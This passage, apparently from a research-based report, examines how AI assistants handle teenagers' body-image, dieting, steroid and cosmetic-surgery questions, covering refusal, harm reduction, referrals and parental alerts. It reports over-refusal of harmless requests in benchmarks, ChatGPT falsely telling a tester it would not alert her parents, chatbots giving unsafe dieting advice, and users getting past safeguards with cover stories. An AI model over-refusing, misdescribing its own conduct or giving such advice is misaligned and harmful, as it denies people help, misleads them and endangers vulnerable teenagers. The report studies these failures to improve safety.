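Encouragingly, searches fell in both groups that saw an advertisement. The larger fall among those sent to the forum suggests that a professional helpline may not always be the best place to send people. They may have been more willing to accept help from people who shared their experience, but they may also have searched less because the forum gave them what they were looking for. The trial counted searches and did not measure anyone's health. The groups are also so unequal that the advertising system, and not only chance, may have influenced who saw what. The result justifies testing different kinds of referral, but it does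 not justify an assistant sending a 14-year-old to such a forum.

### What carries over to an assistant

Altered spellings are a smaller problem for an assistant than for a tag filter, because a language model can usually work out what a misspelled word means. Users instead get around an assistant's safeguards with a cover story, as CCDH's researchers did when they told ChatGPT that they were asking for a friend or a presentation. Such explanations are sometimes true, so an assistant can't treat them all as tricks, but it can fit its answer to the reason given. A girl who is worried about a friend needs to know the warning signs and how to start a conversation, but she doesn't need a diet plan.

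AI assistants have almost the same difficulty as moderators in telling recovery talk from harmful talk. A teenager who writes "Everyone says I'm wasting away" may have anorexia and be pleased about it, may be recovering and find the remarks upsetting, or may be naturally thin and tired of hearing them. A classifier that scores only this message has the same problem as the reviewer who saw only the third image. Developers can reduce the problem by giving the classifier the whole conversation. Unlike Meta's reviewers, an assistant can also ask how she feels about the comments before it decides what kind of help she needs.

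A question is more useful than a banner because the answer lets an assistant respond to different people differently. Tumblr showed the same message to Gerrard, to curious visitors and to people who were seriously ill. By September 2026, however, ChatGPT had almost stopped asking such questions. Good intentions aren't enough to prevent bad responses, since in 2023 Tessa, a support chatbot offered by an American eating-disorder charity, gave users dieting advice.

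The research on recommendations applies less directly to assistants. A feed shows a teenager hundreds of posts a day that she didn't ask for, while an assistant mostly answers her questions. But assistants also make unrequested suggestions, such as the follow-up offers and product recommendations that testers got from ChatGPT. If a boy asks whether surgery can change a jaw and the assistant offers to compare implants, that offer resembles Pinterest's recommendations to Gerrard on a smaller scale. An assistant that remembers past conversations could also bring up his jaw a week later, when he asks for help choosing a jacket.

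Removing a post protects everyone who might have seen it, including people who weren't looking for it. An assistant's reply normally reaches only the person who asked for it. The case for refusing therefore has to rest on how the answer would affect that person, not on the risk of harmful posts spreading from user to user. Refusal may still resemble a tag ban, since a teenager who gets no answer from one chatbot can try another. Nobody seems to have measured how often teenagers do this.

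Private conversations are also much harder to study. Chancellor and Gerrard were able to discover how users evaded moderation because the posts were public. If teenagers have found a reliable way to get an assistant to rate their faces, only the company can see this in the conversations, and Meta's record suggests that the company may not tell outsiders.

Nearly all of this research concerns eating disorders. Word bans are even less suited to cosmetic questions, because people with BDD ask about "rhinoplasty" in the same words as everyone else, while pro-anorexia users have their own vocabulary. A filter that blocked the names of operations would stop a girl with back pain from reading about breast reduction, and it wouldn't help an assistant tell who is ill.

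The experiments on labels may be the most useful for questions about looks. If a notice on a stranger's edited photograph doesn't stop women from comparing themselves with it, a notice on a girl's own edited face probably won't either. This gives developers reason to doubt that an assistant can safely give a teenager a score out of ten, or a picture of herself with a smaller nose, just by adding that the result isn't objective or realistic. Meta's settlement takes a stricter approach to filters, removing them for under-18s instead of labelling them.

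## Should the assistant inform, refuse or help reduce the harm?

An assistant should answer most questions about changing one's looks, including questions about surgery. It should refuse a few things, such as scoring a teenager's face, planning a crash diet or explaining how to injure oneself. Harm reduction makes sense mainly for teenagers who are already doing something dangerous, and even then an assistant can offer much less than a clinic.

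### The case for informing

The argument for informing has four steps:

1. Adolescents have a growing claim to make decisions about their own bodies, and by 16 or 17 that claim is strong.
2. They can't decide well without knowing what a procedure involves, what can go wrong and what the alternatives are.
3. A teenager who knows these things can have a better conversation with her parents and her surgeon.
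4. Information is not consent. A surgeon, and usually a parent, still has to agree before anyone operates.

The last step of the argument works well for surgery but badly for anything a teenager can do alone, so it supports explaining an operation much more than explaining a crash diet. A girl who reads a clear account of nose surgery still has to find a surgeon who will do it, but she could start a crash diet the same evening she read a clear plan for one.

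Research on adolescent decision-making partly supports the first step. The psychologist Laurence Steinberg and his colleagues tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Basic thinking skills reached adult levels at about 16, while impulse control and other aspects of emotional maturity kept developing past 18. So a 16-year-old who thinks about breast reduction for months and talks to a doctor can probably weigh it about as well as an adult, but the same girl may decide badly an hour after a classmate mocks her chest. The tests did not involve cosmetic decisions, though, and people use assistants in both situations.

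The best objection to the second step comes from body dysmorphic disorder (BDD). A girl with BDD can know every risk of a nose operation and still be wrong about how her nose looks. Many young patients have poor insight, so facts about surgery would not correct the belief behind their wish for it. The assistant can't correct that belief by telling the girl her nose looks fine either, because that is reassurance.

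Those who favor informing can reply that facts about BDD are information too. An assistant can say that people who worry about a feature for hours a day seldom feel better after surgery, and that a psychological treatment exists. This is true whatever the feature looks like. But a girl who is certain that her nose is deformed may think the warning applies to other people, so it may not work.

Information can also contain assumptions. In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues (2025) wrote scripts for ten invented children aged 10 to 15 and used each script once with ChatGPT and once with Claude. Some of the children were curious about weight or dieting, some were worried, and two showed signs of an eating disorder. Two others disliked their bodies and wanted to look like their peers. None of the ten asked to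 have their looks rated or asked about surgery.

Both chatbots gave advice readily and asked almost nothing about the child. Much of the advice was sensible, such as sleeping enough, eating regular meals and avoiding drastic diets. But they also presented ways of eating less as healthy habits and gave weight management as a reason to sleep well. A child may take even an accurate tip on eating less to mean that she ought to eat less. The researchers tested models from the winter of 2023–24, so the results are weak evidence about today's assistants, but a new model could make the same mistake without stating anything false.

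People with eating disorders may not notice when a chatbot gives them wrong information. Psychiatric Times' *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (2025) cites a ten-day study of 26 patients who used a chatbot built for their condition. The chatbot gave many inappropriate or incorrect answers, and none of the patients questioned its mistakes. The commentary also argues that validation, which helps with some psychological problems, makes eating disorders worse. That is a good reason for an assistant not to praise a teenager's plan to lose weight, but the assistant can still explain why the plan is dangerous.

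### The case for refusing

One argument for refusal is that some harms to a growing body never fully heal, and an assistant often can't tell which teenagers are ill. It should therefore refuse when a wrong answer could contribute to lasting harm and the user would lose little from a refusal. Both conditions hold for a crash diet, since no healthy 14-year-old needs one. But a girl in pain who asks about breast reduction loses something if she can't find out that a treatment exists, so the argument doesn't apply to her question.

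Clinical ratings give refusal some support. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci and colleagues sent 11,712 prompts about food to three small open-weight models, and an eating disorder clinician on the team rated a sample of 268 replies. She judged every full refusal safe, but only 44.7% of the replies overall. When a prompt asked for a very restrictive meal plan without mentioning any disorder, she rated 71% of each model's answers unsafe.

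Some replies began with a warning, recommending a specialist, but still gave unsafe dietary advice. These were rare, but the researchers think the warning could make a dangerous answer look more responsible than it is. Even for ordinary requests for something to eat, two of the models gave unsafe advice about 30% of the time.

These results don't show that refusing is best for the user, because the clinician rated the replies for safety, not usefulness. The clinicians consulted by Pucci and colleagues also cautioned that refusal is not enough and that a reply should balance safety with empathy. The percentages don't apply to ChatGPT or Claude, because the models tested were far smaller.

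Another argument for refusal is that helping could make the assistant complicit in the norms behind the request. The philosopher Margaret Little describes complicity as endorsing, promoting or unduly benefiting from morally suspect norms. In her view, a surgeon who only wants to relieve a patient's suffering can still be complicit. An assistant that tells a girl a narrower nose would "balance" her face endorses such a norm. If the company that runs the assistant earns money from links to beauty products, it may also benefit from the norm.

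The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Cosmetic procedures* (2017) makes a similar case against the cosmetic industry. By marketing invasive procedures that fit prevailing ideals of appearance, the industry strengthens those ideals and adds to the public health harm of poor body image. The Council also says that some procedures promote norms about gender, disability and race, for example by making women feel that it is unacceptable to look their age or by strengthening preferences for whiter skin.

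The philosopher Heather Widdows argues that debates about beauty focus too much on the people who have the procedures. She says beauty practices also harm the people they make seem abnormal, and indirectly harm everyone. She wants policy-makers to treat beauty as a public health issue, like smoking, rather than as an individual choice. Her argument applies especially to an assistant used by a billion people, because a bias toward small noses in its answers could reach millions of teenagers, whereas a surgeon with the same bias influences a few hundred patients a year.

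But explaining a procedure is different from endorsing the norm behind it. Little thought surgeons could operate if they also worked against the norms that bring patients to them. Similarly, if a 15-year-old asks about skin lightening, an assistant can explain the risks and add that the preference for lighter skin has a history of prejudice behind it. The complicity argument is therefore more relevant to how an assistant should answer than to whether it should.

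Clare Chambers, another philosopher, goes further and suggests that the state may prohibit a harmful practice, such as breast implants, when people choose it because of an oppressive norm. *Should we Prohibit Breast Implants?* defends part of this reasoning by arguing that people have collective obligations to deal with such norms. A ban might weaken a norm because it applies to everyone, so no woman falls behind the others by going without implants. A refusal by one assistant lacks this advantage because the clinics stay open and the girl's classmates still comment on her body. She also doesn't learn what an operation involves.

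Refusing on these grounds also requires the assistant to decide which norms are unjust. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) cites users' autonomy as a reason not to have its models judge for themselves what is good for society. That reason is strong when an adult wants a facelift and weaker when the user is a 13-year-old whose ideas about beauty are still forming. But a 13-year-old who asked about her ears may still resent a lecture on beauty norms, so one sentence about those norms is usually enough.

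The case for refusal is strongest when an adolescent asks the assistant to rate her face. A rating applies a beauty norm directly to a child, can worsen body dysmorphic disorder, and gives her no information she needs for a decision. The assistant can also refuse to give one without withholding any medical facts.

### What teenagers do after a refusal

The usual argument against refusal is that it drives teenagers to forums and rating apps, where the answers are worse. Teenagers do have other places to go, such as Looksmaxxing GPT and the harsher looksmaxxing communities, and when Instagram blocked tags about eating disorders, many users found other spellings. But hardly anyone has studied what people do after an assistant refuses them.

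The closest evidence comes from *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health. It surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, all adults in the United States, and interviewed 16 of them. Thirteen of the users had met a refusal when seeking support. One interviewee described switching from ChatGPT to Gemini after a refusal. One adult's move to another mainstream assistant does not show that teenagers move to rating apps.

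The interviews give more detail on how a refusal feels. One woman felt shame when a chatbot told her that she had raised something inappropriate. A man felt watched and patronised when a chatbot told him to see a doctor after he mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older. Others decided later that the chatbot had been right. On a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful, users on average rated the refusals described in the survey slightly below the midpoint, and professionals rated them just above it. Both groups thought the long-term effects were better than the short-term ones. A psychologically vulnerable teenager may react more strongly, and one professional warned that someone who feels hopeless could conclude that even the AI doesn't want to help.

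Displacement also has to be common before it makes refusal the worse option. Suppose a score from an assistant does one unit of harm and a score from a cruel rating app does three. If the assistant refuses to score 100 teenagers and 33 of them go to the app, the total harm is 99 units, compared with 100 if the assistant had scored them all. Refusing is better unless more than a third of them go to the app. These figures are invented, but they show that "some teenagers will go elsewhere" is not enough to justify giving them scores. The calculation is different for questions about breast reduction, because a good answer helps the teenager, and anyone who goes to a worse source misses that help.

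The wording of a refusal may influence whether people leave. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 adults judge 3,840 replies to requests that could be innocent or harmful. Each participant got a motive to imagine and then saw one of five kinds of reply:

- a flat refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
- a redirection to a related subject
- general information without usable detail
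- a complete answer.

Giving general information without usable detail cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The participant's motive made almost no difference. But people liked complete answers best even when imagining a harmful purpose, so the popularity of a reply is a poor guide to whether an assistant should give it.

The reply that did so well also has a drawback. Zheng and colleagues defined it as deliberately vague, with no statement that the assistant was withholding anything. A 14-year-old who gets a vague answer about muscle-building drugs may think she has heard everything important. One interviewee in Tang and colleagues' study preferred blunt refusals because gentle ones were harder to recognise. An assistant can give the general information and say plainly which part it has left out and why.

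### When harm reduction works

Needle services for people who inject anabolic steroids are a useful test of harm reduction, because the users want to change how they look and many don't intend to stop. For *Variability and dilemmas in harm reduction for anabolic steroid users*, Kimergård and McVeigh (2014) interviewed staff and users in England and Wales. Services supplied sterile needles, sometimes through users who distributed them to others, and some areas had steroid clinics that tested users' livers.

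In *Environments, risk and health harms*, another British interview study, every steroid user had collected sterile equipment, but only about half had asked for further information, and most of those went to steroid clinics. Few had asked how to use the drugs with the least harm. The participants already relied on experienced users and the internet, and earlier research had found that steroid users seldom regard health services as credible.

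An assistant cannot provide needles or blood tests, only the advice that many users did not want. But boys who distrust clinics may listen to a chatbot, since they already look for answers online. Both studies relied on interviews, so neither can show how much the services improved anyone's health.

Philosophers disagree about what justifies harm reduction. King (2020), in *Harm Reduction*, argues that it is justified by giving priority to the people who are worst off, rather than by reducing total harm, as supporters usually claim. These two aims can conflict over steroids. If advice on safer use helps ten boys who already inject but encourages thirty others to start, it may increase total harm while still helping those in most danger.

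An assistant can avoid much of this conflict by giving advice that is useful only to someone already using a drug. It can tell a boy who injects which symptoms need emergency care, why he should never share equipment, and that a doctor can test his blood and help him stop safely. None of this helps another boy choose a drug or plan how to take it.

*An ethical defense of safer supply* (Krieger, 2026) considers a more demanding kind of harm reduction, in which doctors prescribe patients the drug they are addicted to. Krieger defends it as a last resort for severe addictions that have resisted other treatment, and stresses that good evidence supports it and that the patients consent. A teenager asking a chatbot about steroids for the first time meets none of these conditions. He has usually not tried anything else, and he may have no addiction to treat.

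Together, the steroid services and Krieger's argument suggest four conditions for helping someone do something dangerous more safely. The table applies them to the steroid services and to three kinds of request from teenagers.

| Condition | Steroid services | Extreme dieting | Deliberate facial injury | Cosmetic surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person would do it anyway | Often | Often, if already ill | Sometimes | Rarely, since a surgeon must agree |
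| A clearly safer version exists | Yes, with sterile equipment | Not without medical care | No | Yes, with a qualified surgeon |
| The help doesn't recruit beginners | Probably | No, a beginner can use the same plan | No | Mostly |
| Someone checks on the person | In steroid clinics | Not in a chat | No | Yes, before and after |

**Extreme dieting** fails most of the conditions, although doctors sometimes use harm reduction for anorexia. *Harm reduction in severe and long-standing Anorexia Nervosa* describes the approach for patients whose treatment has repeatedly failed. The aim is a weight that allows a tolerable life, even if it is below the ideal range and still carries medical risk. Anorexia may be severe and long-standing in 20% to 30% of people diagnosed with it.

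A 14-year-old who began restricting food this spring is in a very different position. She may still recover fully with early treatment, and a chatbot can't weigh her or test her heart. If it suggests a "safer" version of her fast, it is giving her a diet. It can reduce harm without helping her restrict food by naming the danger signs and urging her to see a doctor that day if she has them, as ChatGPT did in the Youth AI Safety Institute's test.

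Some looksmaxxing communities promote **deliberate facial injury**. An assistant can't offer a safer version, because even a gentler method would cause injury without any benefit. It should refuse to explain any method, say that the practice doesn't work and can do permanent damage, and tell a boy who has already hurt himself to get medical care. It shouldn't scold him, because he may need to say what he did to get the right treatment. Nobody appears to have tested harm reduction for this practice.

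**Surgery** is different because a teenager can't do it alone. A surgeon has to agree, and in most places a parent does too, which makes "they will do it anyway" a weak reason to help. The best way to reduce harm is to support the surgeon's assessment. An assistant can explain how to check a surgeon's qualifications, suggest questions for the consultation, and say why the surgeon will ask about the teenager's mental health. It should refuse to coach the teenager on answers that would get them through a screening for body dysmorphic disorder (BDD).

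The argument for harm reduction is stronger when no clinician will assess the girl first, as when she plans to inject filler herself or let an unqualified person do it. The assistant should refuse to give instructions and explain that filler can block a blood vessel and cause blindness. If she has already been injected, it should tell her which symptoms need emergency care and leave any disapproval for later.

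### OpenAI's safe completions

Developers used to train assistants mainly to choose between answering and refusing, which can make the choice depend more on a question's wording than on its content. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that an older OpenAI model, o3, gave full technical details for setting off pyrotechnics when the question sounded like an engineering problem, but refused to give the same details when it sounded more suspicious.

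OpenAI introduced safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. This training method assesses the safety of the model's answer rather than the user's question, and trains the model to be as helpful as the safety policy allows. In the first of two training stages, the model learns from examples in which a model consults the policy, reasons about it and then answers in full, gives general information without usable detail, or declines with a short reason and a constructive alternative.

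In the second stage, the model practises on safety-related prompts and gets a reward for each reply. One grader scores how safe the reply is (*s*) and another how helpful it is (*h*), both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

Reward = *h* × *s*

Helpfulness includes doing what the user asked and supporting their wellbeing in other ways, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting a safer option. The table uses invented scores to apply the formula to a 14-year-old's request for a diet to lose a lot of weight in a week.

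| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the diet | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives a slightly milder diet with a warning | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Declines, explains the danger, offers help with regular meals and with talking to a doctor | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

Because the formula multiplies the scores, a seriously dangerous answer gets a low reward however helpful it is. A bare refusal also gets a low reward, because it is safe but unhelpful. The second row shows why the safety grader has to be strict. If the grader gave the milder diet a 0.9 for safety because of the warning, the reward would be 0.72, and the model would learn to write the kind of reply that Pucci and colleagues found misleading.

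Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The one trained on safe completions was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on the rest, except that it was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. The researchers also compared GPT-5 with o3, which shows how the products differ but not why, because the two models differ in many other ways. Human reviewers judged pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

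| Comparison | Measure | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | Reviewers rated the answer safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled experiment | Reviewers found it the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | Reviewers rated the answer safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | Reviewers found it the more helpful of the two | 32% | 56% |

The remaining mistakes were also less serious. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

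These are OpenAI's own results. The prompts covered wrongdoing, sexual content, hate speech and private information, but not eating disorders or body image. The method should still work for requests for crash diets and steroids, because the dangerous part is in the answer and the model can leave it out.

OpenAI's grading method suits reassurance seeking less well, because the graders see only the prompt and the final reply. A reply telling a girl with body dysmorphic disorder (BDD) that her nose sounds normal looks safe and helpful, however many times she has asked. So does an accurate description of nose surgery. To cover these cases, OpenAI would have to grade replies in the context of the whole conversation and write a policy that treats repeated reassurance as harmful.

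Later work has gone partly in this direction. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 mental health experts so that it would recognise distress more reliably and guide people to support. By OpenAI's own measure, responses that fell short of its standards dropped by 65% to 80%. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's refusals but steers their content towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

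*CR4T* (2026) fits teenagers' needs most closely. It rewrites replies that are unsafe, or that only refuse, into guidance suited to an adolescent's stage of development. It also points out that most research on adolescents and AI evaluates risks, while comparatively little tries to improve the replies. If a teenager asked for a face rating, a rewrite might replace "I can't rate people" with an explanation of why scores don't help and a question about what prompted the request.

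### How often assistants refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal, or declining a harmless request, can be very common on some subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested leading models on biology questions and found that three refused more than half of the requests written as legitimate research. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the legitimate requests but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusals did not follow the actual risk.

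In other tests, models refused harmless requests much less often. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models instructions for a robot that cares for patients. On average, they refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions, and 44 refused fewer than one in ten. Models that refused more harmless instructions were not reliably better at rejecting dangerous ones. Within some families of safe models, though, the more cautious versions refused more harmless instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused a third of them.

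The subject and design of the test explain much of the difference. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that a model could look well balanced on one set of prompts and refuse far too often on another. Some prompts use alarming words innocently, as when a programmer asks how to "kill" a computer process. Two automated judges agreed almost perfectly about which models over-refused (a correlation of 0.99) but much less about harmful answers in borderline cases (0.36).

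Questions about looks contain many words that could trigger a needless refusal. A girl with back pain may need to mention her breasts, and a boy with asthma may ask whether his steroid inhaler will change his body. Nobody seems to have published a refusal rate for such questions from teenagers. Over-refusal should be easier to measure than most of the harms in this section because judges agree well about it. A developer could start with a few hundred ordinary questions about acne, braces, breast pain and prescribed medicines.

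## When should it refer the teenager to someone else, and should parents be told?

An assistant should direct a teenager to emergency services when her life may be in danger, and to a doctor when a worry or a physical problem is disrupting her life. It should suggest that she talk to a trusted adult when she shouldn't have to deal with something alone. Most questions about looks need no referral. Companies should alert parents only to serious danger, because teenagers say less when they expect their parents to find out, and some parents contribute to the problem.

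### Emergency help, a clinician or a trusted adult

**Emergency help** is for danger that can't wait for an appointment. A teenager needs it if she says she is about to kill herself or has already taken something. She also needs it if she has been restricting food or making herself vomit and then faints, has chest pain or struggles to breathe. A change in her sight or a patch of pale or blotchy skin after a filler injection is also an emergency. The assistant should begin its reply by telling her to call the emergency number and fetch an adult. A teenager who has suicidal thoughts but is in no immediate danger can call or text a crisis line staffed by trained people.

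**A clinician** should see a teenager who spends hours a day on a perceived flaw, misses school because of it or can't stop checking it. So should one who is losing weight fast or whose periods have stopped be seen, and she should go that day if she nearly faints or has a fluttering heartbeat. Physical complaints such as back pain from heavy breasts are also a reason to see a clinician. It is better to see a GP or paediatrician first than a cosmetic surgeon, who can't treat body dysmorphic disorder (BDD). A boy who is certain his jaw is deformed will probably reject help for a "body image problem", but he might see a doctor about the sleep he is losing.

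**A trusted adult** can help when classmates mock a girl's ears, or when she wants a procedure that needs a parent's consent. Younger teenagers usually need an adult for the other referrals as well, since few 13-year-olds can book an appointment and get there alone. If the girl may have BDD, the assistant should suggest that she ask her mother for help seeing a doctor. Asking her mother for an opinion on her nose would just continue the reassurance seeking from the chat.

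Parents may not know to ask whether their teenager has consulted a chatbot. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a survey of American adolescents and young adults, 63% of those who had used a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it.

### How often ChatGPT refers teenagers to help

The Youth AI Safety Institute's assessment of ChatGPT included 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged in advance to warrant a crisis resource. The table shows what the replies contained on accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after ChatGPT for Teens launched.

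| Content of the reply | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Eating disorder prompts only: a crisis hotline | 0% | 0% |
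| Eating disorder prompts only: at least one of the three resources | 78% | 83% |

The share of replies about depression that included a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. For suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%. The share of replies with any resource changed by only three percentage points, or about six prompts, which could be chance, but it was below the Institute's 95% threshold both times.

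ChatGPT now relies more on the adults around the teenager. This works well for a girl if her mother can drive her to a doctor, but it helps less if she is alone at midnight, especially when the reply no longer tells her to act right away.

ChatGPT never named a hotline in its replies about eating disorders. The Institute wants one in every reply where a resource is warranted. Naming a hotline seems less important than getting the girl to a doctor, because a counsellor on the phone can't test her heart. About one in six of these replies offered no professional or medical resource at all, which is more worrying than the missing hotlines. The Institute gives no separate results for BDD.

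ChatGPT also made unnecessary referrals. The psychiatrists thought that none of the 30 prompts about ADHD warranted a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one in reply to 27 of them. The Institute worries that teenagers who keep seeing such referrals will stop reading them before one matters. It didn't test this, but the concern also applies to questions about looks. A girl who sees a helpline after every answer about acne may ignore it when she writes about hurting herself.

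ChatGPT sometimes undercut its own referrals. When a tester asked why she had got her period at 13, ChatGPT said that a paediatrician could check whether puberty had started unusually early, then asked how old she had been so that it could tell her itself. The Institute recommends stopping at the referral. That is right when the next step would be a diagnosis, but the assistant can still explain what the doctor is likely to ask, which would help a girl who has to wait three weeks for an appointment.

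### Do people follow a chatbot's advice to get help?

Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, found no research on whether young people use the resources that chatbots recommend. They cite interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis. None of the adults reported calling a crisis line that the chatbot had suggested, and some found the suggestion distressing.

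A tool built for this purpose did little better. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, nobody said in the follow-up survey that they had used a crisis resource. The most common reasons were that they didn't think it would help (46% of responses) and that they had handled the problem alone (42%). In separate daily surveys, three people reported using one. Many more had opened a list of resources, so looking at resources seems to be much easier than using them.

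Students in *Adolescent Perceptions of an Online Safety Chatbot* were more responsive, and most reported clicking a link to a support site. But clicking a link is quick and doesn't commit a student to talking with anyone.

Following up seems to help. In *Effects of Chatbot Components to Facilitate Mental Health Services Use*, Fitzsimmons-Craft, Rackoff and colleagues randomly varied four features of a chatbot used by 205 people who had screened positive for an eating disorder and were not in treatment. Repeated check-ins and reminders made people more likely to use mental health services. Personalised recommendations and education about eating disorders did not, though the recommendations made the chatbot seem more helpful.

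An assistant could apply this by asking a girl who brings up her eating again whether she managed to see the doctor. It would have to remember the earlier conversation, which some teenagers won't want.

The participants in that trial were probably unusually willing to accept help. D'Adamo, Grammer and colleagues (2024) report in *Rates and correlates of study enrolment and use of a chatbot* that the study was offered to 6,747 adults who had screened positive, and 3% enrolled. People who regularly restricted their food were less likely to enrol.

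In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) studied 60 Australians aged 16 and over who were waiting for eating disorder treatment. Half were randomly assigned to a 30-minute session with a chatbot, and the others read information sheets on the same subjects. Within three months, 28 of the 30 chatbot users had started treatment, compared with 21 of the other 30. So a chat may keep people from dropping off a waiting list, but that is easier than persuading someone to join one.

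Zuromski and colleagues suggest two things developers could try. A chatbot could ask what is stopping the teenager from getting help and respond to that, which has shown promise outside chatbots. It could also connect her directly to a human counsellor instead of giving her a phone number. OpenAI does not currently share ChatGPT conversations with crisis lines, so a girl who calls one has to tell her story again. Passing on her messages would spare her that, but only she should be able to allow it.

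### Alerts to parents

Since September 2025, OpenAI has been able to alert parents when a teenager's conversation suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. At launch, human reviewers decided whether to send an alert, and parents could expect it hours after the conversation, according to MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death*. In August 2026, OpenAI also announced alerts about eating disorders and said it would limit what it shared with parents. These alerts went live on 10 September.

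ChatGPT alerts a parent only if the parent's account is linked to the teenager's. The teenager has to agree to the link and can end it at any time. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) noted this weakness when the controls came out. A girl hiding an eating disorder has an obvious reason to refuse the link or end it. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many families have linked their accounts.

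It is also unclear what triggers an alert about eating. When Engadget asked for examples, OpenAI said only that signs of possible "serious self-harm" could result in one, according to *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. OpenAI has not announced alerts for distress about a nose or skin, unless the teenager also mentions something like self-harm.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the alerts on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's. Testers played four teenagers in crisis, two with eating disorders, and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for a few minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert.

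After reviewing a draft of the assessment, OpenAI explained that alerts work only once accounts have been linked for about three hours. It has since added this to its help pages. The Institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its conclusion that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

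How much the test proves depends on how many accounts had been linked for long enough, which the Institute doesn't report. If 12 had been and none produced an alert, the true rate of alerts in such conversations would probably be below about 22%. If only four had been, it could be as high as about 53%. Either way, the system missed explicit disclosures on accounts where it should have been working.

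The Institute's theory about account history is less certain. Its other tests produced four alerts, all from accounts that testers had used for weeks. But those accounts had also been linked for weeks, so either the history or the length of the link could explain the alerts. To tell which, testers would need accounts that had been linked for a month and used only for homework.

Even the alerts that arrived were of limited use. Before the launch, one came three hours after the first serious disclosure and another came three days after it. The two sent after the launch, one of them about disordered eating, arrived within an hour. But neither included the time of the conversation, and ChatGPT sent no more alerts as testing on those subjects continued.

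Some smaller services respond faster. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) tested five AI therapy apps. Staff at the school-based apps phoned the parent accounts during simulated crises, according to The Nightly's *Some AI mental health apps are harmful for kids, says report*. But these apps still sometimes missed signs of an eating disorder.

### What teenagers hold back

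Doctors have long had to decide what to tell the parents of adolescent patients. *A Matter of Trust*, a review of confidentiality in the treatment of minors with mental disorders, reports that many minors fear their doctor will inform their parents, and that some go without care as a result. In *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), a survey of American high school students, 86% of those with a regular source of care said they would go there for a physical illness, but only 57% would do so for a question about pregnancy, AIDS or drugs that they wanted to keep private.

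The best experiment is Ford and colleagues' *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997). The researchers randomly assigned 562 students at three Californian high schools to hear one of three recordings of a visit to a doctor, then asked the students whether they would go back to that doctor.

| What the doctor said about confidentiality | Students who would return |
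|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% |
| A promise with limits | 62% |
| An unconditional promise | 72% |

A promise of either kind also raised the share of students who would disclose sensitive information, from 39% to 46.5%. The students heard a recording of a doctor, so the figures may not apply to chatbots. The effect could well be larger with chatbots, because a teenager can leave one more easily than a consulting room and switch to another that sends no alerts.

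The middle row is the closest to an assistant with parental alerts. It suggests that admitting the limits of privacy reduces trust somewhat, but less than saying nothing does. In one of the Institute's tests, ChatGPT told the tester that it wouldn't contact her parents, even though the account was registered to a 16-year-old and linked to a parent's, with alerts switched on. A girl who believes that may reveal more the first time, but she is unlikely to do so again after her mother gets an email.

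At the start of a sensitive conversation, ChatGPT should tell the teenager that it can't promise complete privacy, and that a linked parent may get an alert if she seems to be in serious danger. If there is time, it should also encourage her to tell her parents before the alert arrives.

Whether alerts do more good than harm depends heavily on how well they work. Suppose 50 teenagers with eating disorders would confide in an assistant without alerts, but ten of them would not if it had alerts. If the alerts catch half of the other 40, 20 families learn about an illness they may have missed, while ten teenagers lose a source of advice. If the alerts catch only four, the tradeoff looks much worse. These numbers are invented, but the Institute's results give reason to worry that the real system is closer to the second case.

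Alerting parents to a possible eating disorder is still worthwhile when there are signs of physical danger. Teenagers often hide these illnesses, and a parent, unlike a chatbot, can take a child to a doctor. The case for an alert is much weaker when a girl is merely curious about nose surgery. Asking puts her in no danger, her parents will usually hear about it before any surgeon operates, and an alert would mainly teach her to ask somewhere else.

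### When a parent is the problem

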